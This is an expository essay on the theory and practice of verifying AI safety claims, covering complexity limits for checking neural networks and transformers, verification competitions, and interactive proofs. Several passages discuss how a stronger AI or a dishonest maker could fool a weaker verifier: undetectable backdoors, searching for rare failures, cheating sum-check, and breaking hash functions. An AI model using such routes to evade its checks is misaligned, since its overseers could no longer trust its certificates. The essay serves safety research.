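Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, recommends certificates for a different reason. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. It is low for a million zeros and high for most strings of a million random digits. Chaitin showed that every sound theory has a limit beyond which it cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds that limit. If it could, a short program could search the theory's proofs for such a string and print it, so the string would not be complex. Hasan uses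 the same argument to prove that for large n no sound theory can prove "x complies with the safety policy and has complexity above n". Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all complex behaviour that complies with the policy, so each action should carry its own certificate.

This conclusion does not follow, because the theory may be able to prove that x complies even if it cannot prove that x is complex. For instance, if the policy forbids digits, a gate can check any message by reading it, however random the message is. Certificates save the gate from having to search for a proof, but they cannot overcome incompleteness where it occurs.

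The trilemma does not apply to gates that may reject safe programs. Its proof relies on completeness to force the verifier to decide the hardest cases, which these gates can reject. Gumbau Mezquita considers verifiers that sometimes reject a system even though all the behaviour they observe is correct. He argues that such a verifier either approves nothing or rejects some safe system, and so gives no ground for trust. But rejecting a safe system disadvantages its developer without making the verifier's approvals less reliable. Elsewhere he grants that a verifier could quickly check proofs attached to a system's actions, with the drawback that it would block some safe actions.

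Melo and colleagues come close to recommending such a gate. They want developers to build systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems afterwards. They also propose a filter that submits each output to the judge and replaces any unacceptable output with one the judge is known to accept. The filter works for any model that halts, and nobody has to analyse the model, but it can enforce only rules that a program can check on the outputs it receives. For example, a filter that blocks digits would not stop a model from spelling out the password in words. Melo and colleagues recognise that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

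Proofs are also more reliable than limited scores over a long series of updates. If the gate requires a proof that each new version never prints the password, then no version in the series will print it, provided the theory is sound and the gate stays the same. If the program may also rewrite the gate, the old gate has to approve a new one that relies on proofs in the same theory, and the Löbian obstacle applies again. Developers can prevent the program from changing the gate's code, or they can follow Davis's Milawa and accept a new gate only with a proof that it approves nothing the original rules would reject.

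## A finished neural network checked against a safety property

A company that has finished training a neural network has only one program to check, whereas a gate for self-modifying programs has to judge whatever program comes next. As Melo and colleagues pointed out, such a network always halts, and if its inputs have a fixed size, a verifier can try them all. The obstacle is then the amount of computation required rather than undecidability.

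Safety questions about a network can become undecidable when developers give it tools, a memory and unlimited running time. Suppose B can write files and run indefinitely. A user tells it to test the odd numbers in turn and print the password if it finds a perfect number, one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Nobody knows whether an odd perfect number exists, so nobody knows whether B, if it follows the instruction, will ever print the password. Each step is still a fixed calculation with the same weights, but the network now acts as the control unit of a Turing machine, with the files as its memory. No general method can answer every question about such machines. A cap on memory and running time makes the questions decidable again, as it did for the gate.

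### A logic puzzle inside a network

The best-studied networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether any input within given limits produces an output within given limits is NP-complete. This means that the problem is in NP and that every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. It is in NP because an input that produces such an output is a certificate, which a verifier can check by running the network once.

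To show that the question is hard, they translated a standard puzzle called 3-SAT into it. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, each with three alternatives, and asks whether some choice of true or false for the variables satisfies every clause. Take the clause "p or q or not r", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU is enough to evaluate it:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))

If at least one alternative holds, the sum p + q + (1 − r) is at least 1, so y is 1. If none holds, the sum and y are both 0. A network that does this for all n clauses and adds up the results outputs n exactly when its input solves the puzzle. A fast way to find out whether a network can reach a given output would therefore also solve these puzzles quickly.

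Setting every variable to ½ would satisfy every clause, so Katz and colleagues add units to exclude fractions. The formula they print still allows ½, but this is easy to repair. The expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring these expressions to add up to 0 excludes fractions.

Limiting the network to a few inputs does not necessarily make it easier to check. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for narrow networks by encoding all the variables of a puzzle in the base-4 digits of a single number, with 1 for true and 3 for false.

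A safety claim states that no permitted input leads to a bad output, which is the complement of the question Katz and colleagues studied. Deciding whether the claim is true is therefore coNP-complete, and the developer may have no short certificate to offer even when it is true.

### Allowing a few failures

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) shows that the problem remains coNP-complete even when the network may fail occasionally, if the permitted failure rate is small enough. The proof takes a logical formula with m variables and builds a system that acts safely on an m-bit input if the formula is true for that input, and unsafely otherwise. If the formula is a tautology, the system is perfectly safe. If not, the system fails on at least one of its 2<sup>m</sup> inputs, so its failure rate is at least 2<sup>−m</sup>. The system can therefore meet a permitted failure rate below 2<sup>−m</sup>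 only if it never fails.

The theorem does not show that verifying a failure rate below about one in a billion is intractable, although Yao argues that it is and that high-stakes systems need such a rate. One in a billion is smaller than 2<sup>−m</sup> only if m is at most 29, and a computer can easily try all 537 million inputs of that length. For longer inputs, the verifier can use random tests. If none of three billion random tests fails, the failure rate is below one in a billion with about 95 per cent confidence.

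However, random tests give little protection against someone who searches for the rare bad input. Yao expects capable AI systems to search for such inputs themselves. A guarantee against this must cover every input, so the hardness result applies to it.

### Transformers and texts of any length

Language models are transformers, networks in which each position in a text can draw on information from other positions through a process called attention. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a simplified version in which each position attends only to the one with the highest score. The transformer reads a text and either accepts or rejects it. They prove that determining whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems a program can solve with an exponential amount of memory.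 If "accept" stands for an unsafe response, solving this problem means determining whether the model is ever unsafe.

The proof relies on small transformers that can check very long records. For example, a text might list the successive values of a counter, and the transformer can use attention to compare each entry with the matching part of the previous one. A transformer with a number of components polynomial in n can reject every text shorter than 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> symbols but accept some longer one. When n is 10, that is more than 10<sup>308</sup> symbols. The counterexample may therefore be too long for anyone to produce, whereas a ReLU network's bad input is short enough to write down.

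This result does not depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP, because theorists have proved that no polynomial-time program can answer the hardest questions in EXPSPACE. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether two transformers accept exactly the same texts has the same complexity. A company therefore has no efficient general method for showing that a new model behaves just like an old one it trusts.

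The result assumes that texts can have any length. If they have to fit within a model's context window, a bad text is short enough to serve as a certificate, and the question is in NP again. However, verification can become harder if calculations may use any finite number of digits, rather than the fixed number that real hardware uses. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, Marco Sälzer and others showed in 2026 that it is then undecidable for some transformers with more realistic attention.

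### What a verifier of equal size gains

Suppose that B reads messages of exactly ten characters, each a letter or a space. There are 27<sup>10</sup> such messages, or about 206 trillion. If A can test a million of them per second, the full check takes six and a half years. A verifier a thousand times faster could check all twelve-character messages in just under five years, but thirteen characters would take it 128 years. Making the verifier a thousand times faster therefore lets it check messages only about two characters longer, and giving it the same computing power as B helps very little.

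Tools for ReLU networks do better by testing whole regions of inputs at once. If we know which units are on (passing on a positive sum) and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula, whose worst output is routine to calculate. The difficulty is the number of on-off combinations. The networks that Katz and colleagues tested, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each have 300 units and so up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>.

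Many units stay on or stay off throughout the region of interest. If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the unit max(0, x − y + 3) is always on, whereas max(0, x − y) could be on or off. A tool calculates the range of each unit's input, layer by layer, to bound the network's output. If the bounds are too loose to settle the property, the tool picks an undecided unit and treats the "on" and "off" cases as separate problems. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, as one example of this procedure.

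Each split can double the work, so the worst case is still exponential. But in the aircraft tests, the number of nested splits stayed well below 300. Proof time depended heavily on the size of the region. Around one test point, Katz and colleagues proved in 6 seconds that the network's advice stayed the same when each input could vary by 0.01. When each input could vary by 0.1, the proof took four hours.

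### What current tools can check

In *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses several of these hardness results to argue that nobody can guarantee alignment in general, but acknowledges that the results concern only the worst case.

An annual competition tests how well the tools work in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on thirteen tools from eleven teams. The main track had 3,373 problems, with an average time limit of a little over two minutes. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives the best result by any tool on some of the problem sets.

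| Network | Parameters | Property | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | Correct advice for given ranges of five readings | 186 of 186 |
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | The controlled system stays within safe states | 12 of 12 |
| Generator of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | The car in the image is at the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
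| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to an image do not change its label | 160 of 200 |

The aircraft problems originally took between seconds and days to solve, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve them all within about two minutes each. The percentages are not typical success rates, because the organisers of some sets removed the easy problems first.

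A single proof can cover far more inputs than any test. An image in the last set consists of 3,072 colour values. If each value can change by up to two steps in either direction on a scale of 255, there are up to 5<sup>3072</sup> possible images, or about 10<sup>2147</sup>. But the proof covers only these variations of one image, and the next image needs a new proof. Katz and colleagues tried to prove a similar property for all inputs at once, but succeeded only on small networks.

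The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of the problems set for it allow only one pixel to change. The two transformers in one image-classification set have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The nearest thing to a language model is a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, which receives each sentence as a list of 30 numbers. A much larger model produces those numbers, and the proof does not cover that model. B has billions of weights, which makes it far larger than any of the networks in the competition.

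These are also not cases of equal power. A graphics processor can run most of these networks once in milliseconds, so a verifier with two minutes has tens of thousands of times as much computing time as the run it is checking.

The verifiers also make mistakes. One tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one such answer. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like the tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would be particularly useful for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using Claude Code, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems in the main track with no recorded errors, so an AI system can already write a good verifier for networks much smaller than itself.

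### Building networks that are easy to check

We can infer little from success on these problems about a network whose maker has something to hide. Yao notes that, under cryptographic assumptions, a model's maker can give it behaviour that no polynomial-time examiner can detect, including examiners as large as the model.

Two networks with identical behaviour may differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. For example, Relusplitter, a program in the competition, rewrites networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify. A cooperative maker can instead make verification easier.

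The best-documented approach is certified training, which rewards a network for outputs that a verifier can easily bound. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way for the competition. One of them labelled 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could also prove, for 66.0 per cent of the images, that no change of up to two steps in each colour value would alter the correct label. It reached the time limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 6.6 per cent. A wider network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4 per cent, but the proportion with a proof fell to 60.3 per cent and the time-outs more than doubled. Ordinary networks label over 95 per cent of such images correctly, so making a network checkable lowers its accuracy considerably.

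Other designers start with a structure that makes verification easier. Two-level lattice networks combine linear functions by taking minimums and maximums, and specialised algorithms can verify them quickly. The examples in the competition have up to 67 million parameters, but only two inputs and one output.

The controllers in the table show how a certificate can cover unlimited running time. The designers train one network to steer a machine and a second to mark out a set of states. The verifier checks that every state in the set is safe, and that one step from any of them leads to a state still in the set. If both are true, a machine that starts in the set stays safe however long it runs. The best tools settled all twelve of these problems, six by finding a flaw. But these machines have between two and six state variables, and it is hard to see how anyone would define such a set for an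 agent whose state includes its files and every web page it has read.

Work on verifying transformers is so far mostly theoretical. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformers that cannot encode enormous counters. They show that one restriction on attention lowers the complexity of verification from EXPSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have certificates that a verifier can check in exponential time. That is still far too slow. Developers might instead train a model to prove each of its answers, without certifying the model as a whole.

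## A weak verifier that checks a far stronger prover

A developer who has no short certificate for a true safety claim about a network might still convince a customer by answering questions. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof, in which a verifier questions a prover about a claim and then accepts or rejects it. The verifier may flip coins, and each question may depend on the earlier answers. An interactive proof has to meet three conditions:

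- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover who follows the protocol convinces the verifier with high probability.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with high probability, whatever the prover does.
- The verifier runs in polynomial time.

Soundness holds even against provers with unlimited computing power, so A can have far less computing power than B. A probability of two in three is enough to count as "high probability" because the verifier can raise it by repeating the protocol and taking the majority result.

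### What questions add to a written proof

Suppose two diagrams each consist of unlabelled dots, some of them joined by lines. The diagrams are the same if rearranging the dots of the first, with their lines still attached, produces the second. A prover can show that they are the same by giving the rearrangement. If they are different, nobody knows a kind of short written proof that would show it in every case.

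A verifier can test a prover's claim that two diagrams of connected dots are different. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one diagram, shuffles its dots at random and asks the prover which diagram it came from. If the diagrams differ, a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one the verifier chose, so the prover can only guess. The chance that a false claim passes 20 rounds is less than one in a million. *MIP\* = RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) points out that the prover sends only one bit per round.

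The coin flips are essential. If the verifier chose its questions by a fixed rule, the prover could work them out in advance and write down the whole conversation. The verifier could then check that transcript as an ordinary certificate, so questioning without randomness works only for problems in NP.

### Counting solutions without listing them

The shuffling test works only for diagrams. A more general method is the sum-check protocol, which lets a prover show how many solutions a logical formula has. The claim that no input makes a network misbehave can take this form, as the claim that a certain formula has 0 solutions. A small example is

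(x<sub>1</sub> or x<sub>2</sub>) and (not x<sub>1</sub> or x<sub>3</sub>).

Of the eight combinations of true and false, four satisfy this formula. To check that count without trying all the combinations, the verifier first turns the formula into a polynomial. It writes 1 for true and 0 for false, and replaces "not a" with 1 − a, "a and b" with ab, and "a or b" with a + b − ab. The result is

g = (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>)(1 − x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>3</sub>).

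This equals 1 for each solution and 0 otherwise, so the number of solutions is the sum of g over all eight combinations. But g is also defined for inputs that are neither true nor false, such as x<sub>1</sub> = 10, and the protocol relies on its values at such inputs.

Both parties calculate modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101, so −88 becomes 13. Because 101 is prime, a polynomial of degree d that is not zero everywhere has at most d roots. The prime must also be larger than any possible count, so that different counts have different remainders.

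1. The prover leaves x<sub>1</sub> open, calling it X, and adds up g over the four combinations of x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub>. It sends the result, 2 + X − X². The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed count, and they do, since 2 + 2 = 4. It then picks a random challenge, say 10, at which the polynomial equals 13.
2. The prover now has to show that g adds up to 13 when x<sub>1</sub> is 10. It leaves x<sub>2</sub> open and sends 21 + 72X. The values at 0 and 1 are 21 and 93, which add up to 114, or 13 modulo 101. The verifier picks the challenge 7, which gives 20.
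3. With x<sub>1</sub> = 10 and x<sub>2</sub> = 7, the prover sends 73 + 76X. The values at 0 and 1 add up to 222, or 20. The verifier picks the challenge 3, which gives 99.
4. The verifier calculates g(10, 7, 3) itself. It is (−53) × 21 = −1113, or 99, so the verifier accepts.

Each round removes one variable. With 100 variables, the verifier needs 100 rounds and one evaluation of g, instead of having to try all 2<sup>100</sup> combinations.

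Now suppose the prover claims 5 solutions. It cannot send the true first polynomial, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so it has to invent another. The table compares an honest run with one possible attempt to cheat.

| | Claim of 4 | Claim of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First polynomial | 2 + X − X² | 2 + 2X − X² |
| Its value at 10 | 13 | 23 |
| Second polynomial | 21 + 72X | 21 + 82X |
| Its value at 7 | 20 | 90 |
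| Third polynomial | 73 + 76X | 73 + 45X |
| Its value at 3 | 99 | 6 |
| The verifier's own value of g(10, 7, 3) | 99 | 99 |

The cheating prover passes the check in every round, but each time it has to defend another false value, and the verifier can calculate the last one. The prover escapes only if a challenge falls where its false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so at most 2 of the 101 possible challenges help the prover in the first round. The later polynomials have degree 1, so at most one challenge helps it in each of those rounds. The verifier therefore accepts a false count with probability at most 4/101, or about 4 per cent. Two independent runs reduce this to 0.16 per cent, and a larger prime reduces it much further.

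The verifier must keep each challenge secret until it has received the prover's polynomial. A prover that knew the first challenge would be 10 could send 61 + 86X − X². Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, and its value at 10 is 13, which is the true value. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the protocol, and the verifier would accept the false count.

The verifier accepts the count because of its own checks and a theorem about the roots of polynomials. It therefore doesn't need to know or trust the prover's axioms, and it doesn't need the reflection principle that A lacked in the greenhouse example.

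### What one prover or several can show

Adi Shamir extended this method in 1990 to every question in PSPACE, such as whether the host can guarantee a win in the guest-list game. Interactive proofs with one prover go no further than PSPACE, because a program with a polynomial amount of memory can go through the possible conversations one by one and work out how often the best possible prover would succeed. The class of questions with interactive proofs, called IP, is therefore equal to PSPACE. The theorem assumes a single untrusted prover of unlimited power.

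A verifier can check still more if it can separately question two provers who may agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions begin. In an example adapted from Ji and colleagues, everyone at a party has quarrelled with the same number of people, and the provers claim that they can divide the guests between two rooms so that at least 90 per cent of the quarrelling pairs are apart. The verifier knows that either this is true or no division separates more than 60 per cent. It picks a quarrelling pair at random. For each prover, it separately chooses one person from the pair and asks which room that person is in. If it asks both provers about the same person, their answers must match. Otherwise, they must differ.

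If the claim is true, the provers can pass at least 95 per cent of the time. If it is false, they pass at most 90 per cent of the time, and repeating the test makes the difference clear. A single prover that heard both questions could make its answers fit each other. Two separate provers have to commit to a division, and the verifier reads two bits of it instead of the whole list. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund used this kind of spot check to show that MIP, the class of questions that a verifier can check with several provers, equals NEXP, whose questions can have exponentially long certificates.

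MIP* is the corresponding class when the provers share entangled quantum particles. The provers can use entanglement to coordinate their answers better than any prearranged plan would allow, though they can't use it to send messages. In one standard game, two players each receive a random bit and answer with a bit. They win if their answers differ when both received a 1 and match otherwise. Without entanglement, they win at most 75 per cent of the time, but with it they can win about 85 per cent. Entanglement could help dishonest provers cheat, but it could also let honest provers prove more.

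Ji and colleagues proved that MIP* = RE. RE is the class of yes-or-no questions for which some program can confirm every "yes" in finite time, though it may run forever when the answer is "no". "Does this program halt?" is in RE because one can run the program and wait for it to stop. RE also contains every decidable question, including the EXPSPACE questions about transformers.

The protocol turns any program into a game for two provers. If the program halts, entangled provers can win every time. If it never halts, they can win at most half the time. The verifier's work depends on the length of the program's text, not on how long the program runs.

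To construct this protocol, Ji and colleagues start with a series of games, where game n tests whether the program halts within n steps. They then show how to compress game 2<sup>n</sup> into one that takes the verifier about as much work as game n. The provers generate their own questions by measuring their entangled particles, and the verifier tests whether they have measured correctly. Finally, they define a series of games that refers to its own compressed version, much as the trick candidate for the automated gate referred to its own text. This covers every possible running time at once. But the longer the program takes to halt, the more entanglement the provers need.

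### Halting and never halting

A polynomial-time verifier can therefore check claims that a program halts, even though the halting problem is undecidable. But safety claims, such as "this program never prints the password", are usually more like the claim that a program never halts, and no protocol of this kind can verify every true claim of that form.

Suppose a protocol let entangled provers convince a verifier that a program never halts, whenever that was true. A search program could then confirm any such claim without the provers, by trying strategies with more and more entanglement, and with greater and greater precision, until it found one that convinced the verifier often enough. Running this search alongside the original program would decide the halting problem, because either the program would halt or the search would confirm that it never does. Deciding the halting problem is impossible,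 so no such protocol exists. Provers can still establish that many particular programs never halt.

If the provers share no entanglement, they don't help the verifier overcome any logical limit. Every question in PSPACE or NEXP is decidable, so the verifier could answer it alone with enough time and memory.

Ji and colleagues give each prover a separate quantum system. In a more general model, both provers act on one system, and the order of their measurements must make no difference. Lin's *MIP<sup>co</sup> = coRE* (2025) proves that the result is reversed in this model. The provers can convince a verifier that a program never halts, but no protocol works for every program that does halt.

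This probably won't help anyone certify software. If finite quantum devices could always come close to the winning strategy, the search described above would find it and decide the halting problem, which is impossible. So for some programs that never halt, the provers would need an infinite system. It is also unknown whether the extra strategies are physically possible. Lin notes that a known game for telling the two models apart has question and answer sets of around 10<sup>20</sup>, too large for an experiment.

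### What the honest prover has to compute

Completeness requires an honest prover that can produce the answers. In the sum-check protocol with 100 variables, computing the first polynomial directly means summing g over 2<sup>99</sup> combinations. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Wang, 2025) states that an honest prover needs more than polynomial time to use the protocol for general computations.

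A prover may therefore know that a claim is true but be unable to prove it this way. Suppose B has found that a formula with 100 variables has no solutions. A good solver can often establish this quickly by ruling out huge blocks of combinations at once. But the sum-check protocol requires values of the polynomial at inputs other than 0 and 1, where the solver's shortcuts may not apply. For example, "x<sub>1</sub> and not x<sub>1</sub>" has no solution, and its polynomial x<sub>1</sub>(1 − x<sub>1</sub>) is 0 at both 0 and 1, but at 10 it equals −90. B has to add up such values over a vast number of combinations.

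The difficulty remains even for a prover that could instantly solve every NP problem, such as deciding whether a formula has a solution. The known protocols require the prover to count solutions, which seems to be harder. Theorists have not found a protocol in which a prover that can answer the original question can always prove its answer. If A and B have equal computing resources and B uses most of its own to find an answer, it may not have enough left to produce the proof.

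*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) studies checkers that need the prover to do only the original task. Suppose a program P is meant to compute a function f. A checker receives an input x and may run P on x and any other inputs. It accepts if P is correct on every input, and reports a fault with high probability if P's answer for x is wrong.

A checker can test the answers of a program P that decides whether two diagrams are the same. If P answers "different", the checker uses the shuffling test, asking P to compare the first diagram with shuffled copies of one or the other. If P answers "same", the checker marks a dot in each diagram and asks P whether the marked diagrams are still the same. By repeating this, it can match the dots one at a time, and then it checks the complete rearrangement directly. The checker only asks questions that P is supposed to be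 able to answer.

A checker should also do less work than the computation it checks, because otherwise it could just repeat the computation. Rūsiņš Freivalds found such a check for multiplying two tables of numbers. If each table is 1,000 by 1,000, the usual method takes a billion multiplications. To check the product, the checker multiplies it by a random column of 0s and 1s. It then multiplies the second table by the same column, multiplies the first table by the result, and compares the two answers. This takes about three million multiplications and detects a wrong product at least half the time, so a few repetitions with new random columns will probably catch an error.

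The checker verifies P's answer for one input, not P in general. P is a fixed program whose answer to one question cannot depend on earlier questions, so it is a more limited opponent than the prover in an interactive proof. It is not known whether NP-complete problems have such checkers. Silvio Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* shows that they would have checkers in a broader sense if a special type of cryptographic proof exists.

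### Provers who do little extra work

The survey *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* explains that interactive proofs had limited practical use because the honest prover needed so much computation. They were mainly useful when the prover already had something the verifier lacked, such as a secret NP certificate.

In *Delegating Computation*, the full version of a 2008 paper, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) consider claims that a particular polynomial-time computation gives a particular result. Their honest prover also runs in polynomial time, and their verifier takes little more time than it needs to read the input. They call such provers "muggles", after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. Theorists call such proofs doubly efficient.

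The protocol treats the computation as a circuit, with layers of additions and multiplications between the input and the output. The prover begins with a claim about the output. Each value in a layer equals a sum over the layer below, so the sum-check protocol can turn a claim about one layer into a claim about the next one down. The last claim is about the input, which the verifier has, so it can check that claim itself. The prover's work stays polynomial in the size of the circuit because these sums run over parts of the actual circuit, not over every possible combination of variables. The verifier's work grows with the number of layers but very little with their width.

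This could greatly reduce the six and a half years that A needed to test B on all 206 trillion ten-character messages. A circuit could run B on all of them in parallel and combine the results in about 48 further layers. Checking a proof about this circuit would not take A much longer than checking a proof about a single run. However, the prover would have to carry out all 206 trillion runs and then do more work to prove the result, so a B with the same computing resources as A could not be the prover.

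Circuits with many layers are a problem for this method because the verifier has to do work for each layer. *Constant-round interactive proofs for delegating computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016) gives a protocol for long computations that use only a modest amount of memory. The protocol takes a fixed number of rounds, however long the computation is. Computations that need both a lot of time and a lot of memory are probably beyond any such protocol. If a short conversation with a weak verifier could settle the result, a program could also find it with little memory by going through the possible conversations. Most theorists doubt that every long computation can be done with so little memory.

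A doubly efficient proof shows only that someone ran a given program correctly. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of verified computation, distinguishes this from showing that the program does what its users want. A proof that B's weights produced a certain reply doesn't show that the reply is safe. To certify safety, the company has to express it as the result of a computation, as in the test of every ten-character message.

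### Arguments that rely on cryptography

Succinct arguments avoid the memory problem by weakening soundness, so that they protect the verifier only against provers with limited computing power. The prover first rewrites the record of its computation in a highly redundant format called a probabilistically checkable proof. This format spreads any error in the computation so widely that a verifier can detect it by reading a few random places.

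The rewritten record is too long to send, so the prover sends a short fingerprint of it, computed with a hash function. When the verifier asks to see certain parts of the record, the prover sends them with data showing that they match the fingerprint. A dishonest prover would have to find different records with the same fingerprint. Such records exist, but finding them should be computationally infeasible.

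Micali also removed the need for interaction between the prover and the verifier. The prover applies the hash function to its own messages and uses the results as the verifier's challenges. If the hash function behaves like a random function, every computation has a short certificate of its result.

An ordinary interactive proof is sound against any prover, but an argument fails if the prover can break the cryptography. This limitation is significant if B is far stronger than A. Finding two records with the same 256-bit fingerprint by brute force takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, so a larger data centre would make no practical difference. But if B discovered a weakness in the hash function, it might be able to get A to accept false claims.

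Practical systems also have to keep the prover's overhead down. Woodcock and colleagues reviewed 128 papers in 2022 and found that implementations still seemed limited to fairly small computations, mainly because this overhead was so high.

### Errors in the proof systems

The soundness of a protocol is a mathematical result, and people make mistakes in proving and applying it. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger, 2024) lists several. The public setup data for one proof system contained extra information that made the system insecure, which affected the cryptocurrency Zcash. One paper understated the probability of successful cheating. A description of how to replace the verifier's challenges with hashes left out some values that the prover should have hashed, which made several implementations vulnerable.

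Garvía Bosshard and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to check the security proof of the sum-check protocol. They proved the protocol secure for any mathematical objects that satisfy a short list of axioms, then proved that ordinary polynomials satisfy those axioms. As far as they know, this was the first machine-checked security proof for a protocol whose number of rounds depends on the input.

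By their theorem, an honest prover always succeeds, and a dishonest one succeeds with probability at most the number of variables times the polynomial's total degree, divided by the number of possible challenges. For the example above, this gives 3 × 4/101, or 12/101. They mention that the highest degree in any single variable can replace the total degree, which gives 6/101. Counting the lucky challenges separately in each round gives the bound of 4/101.

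The Isabelle proof covers only the mathematical protocol. A program implementing the verifier could still skip a check or use predictable challenges.

### A model checker that proves its answers

*iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, May 2026) presents a working model checker that uses these ideas. A model checker determines whether a finite system, such as a chip design, has a property that the user has written in a formal language. One such property is that the system can always return to its starting state. iSMC finds the answer and then proves it to a separate verifier. Other model checkers that produce certificates send a written certificate, which can be exponentially long in the worst case.

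iSMC avoids the enormous sums of the basic sum-check protocol by reusing the solver's own data. The solver stores logical formulas as decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no tests with the repeated parts merged. The formula in the sum-check example amounts to "if x<sub>1</sub> then x<sub>3</sub>, otherwise x<sub>2</sub>", so its diagram needs only three tests. To evaluate a corresponding polynomial at any point, the prover does one small calculation per test and never goes through the eight combinations. A diagram for a formula with many variables can also be small, though it isn't always.

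The prover sends the verifier a list of the operations the solver performed on these diagrams, but not the diagrams themselves. The verifier then works backwards through the list, asking for the values of polynomials at random points, until it reaches claims it can check alone. Its running time depends on the number of variables and the length of the list, but not on how long each operation took the solver.

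Czerner and colleagues measured resource use on 53 problems from a 2025 hardware competition, keeping only those that iSMC finished within 15 minutes. They also compared iSMC with NuSMV, an established model checker that doesn't prove its answers.

| Comparison | Average |
|---|---|
| iSMC's solver against NuSMV | 5.84 times slower |
| Solving and proving against solving alone | 2.00 times slower |
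| Verifier against prover | 33.4 times faster |

The verifier never needed more than 3.6 seconds. It drew its challenges from a range of about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> numbers, and its probability of accepting a wrong answer was never above about one in four million. So a solver that can find the answer can also prove it with roughly twice the computation, which is feasible for a prover with little computing power to spare. At present, the slower solver adds more computation than the proof does. Czerner and colleagues attribute the slowness mainly to a standard shortcut that iSMC doesn't yet support, because nobody knows how to certify it efficiently.

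Checking takes almost as long as proving when the solver performs a very long list of operations on small diagrams. In the worst case, the list grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

To save memory, Czerner and colleagues developed a version in which the verifier asks its questions in reverse order, so the solver can discard diagrams as it goes. Together with a new library for handling the diagrams, this reduced memory use about sixteenfold. But the prover learns some challenges before it has to give the polynomials they test, so it could cheat in the same way as the prover that knew the first challenge would be 10. The reverse order is sound only if the prover doesn't remember earlier questions. Czerner and colleagues consider this reasonable for a prover that may be faulty but isn't malicious, and suggest inspecting its code to make sure it stores nothing. A company worried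 that B might deceive it would have to use the original order and accept the higher memory use.

Either version also needs a property that the user can write as a formula, since the verifier evaluates polynomials built from that formula. If the claim depends on human judgement, which theorists can model as an oracle, the verifier has no such formula. And iSMC's prover is a conventional program that follows the protocol exactly, whereas a language model would have to learn to give answers that a verifier can check.

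## Claims that depend on human judgement

Suppose the company wants B to draft contracts. A person has to judge whether a clause is clear and fair, and nobody can write that judgement down as a formula. Complexity theorists model the person as an oracle, a black box that can be questioned but not inspected. A claim such as "every clause in this contract is fair" may depend on thousands of the oracle's answers, but the company wants to pay for only a few.

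### Why sum-check fails

In the sum-check example, the verifier finished by calculating g(10, 7, 3), which it could do because g was a formula and could be evaluated at 10 as well as at 0 and 1. Now let x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> record whether a contract includes each of three optional clauses, and let H be 1 if a human judge finds the contract fair and 0 otherwise. The judge can assess all eight possible contracts. But a clause is either included or left out, so the point (10, 7, 3) doesn't describe a contract and the judge can't assess it.

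A standard formula extends H to such points by adding up the judge's eight answers, each multiplied by a weight. At (10, 7, 3), a contract's weight is the product of three factors: 10 if it includes clause 1 and −9 if not, 7 or −6 for clause 2, and 3 or −2 for clause 3. The contract with all three clauses has weight 210, and the one with none has weight −108. No weight is zero, even modulo 101, so changing any one answer changes the total. The verifier would therefore need all eight answers to check the value, and with 100 optional clauses it would need 2<sup>100</sup>.

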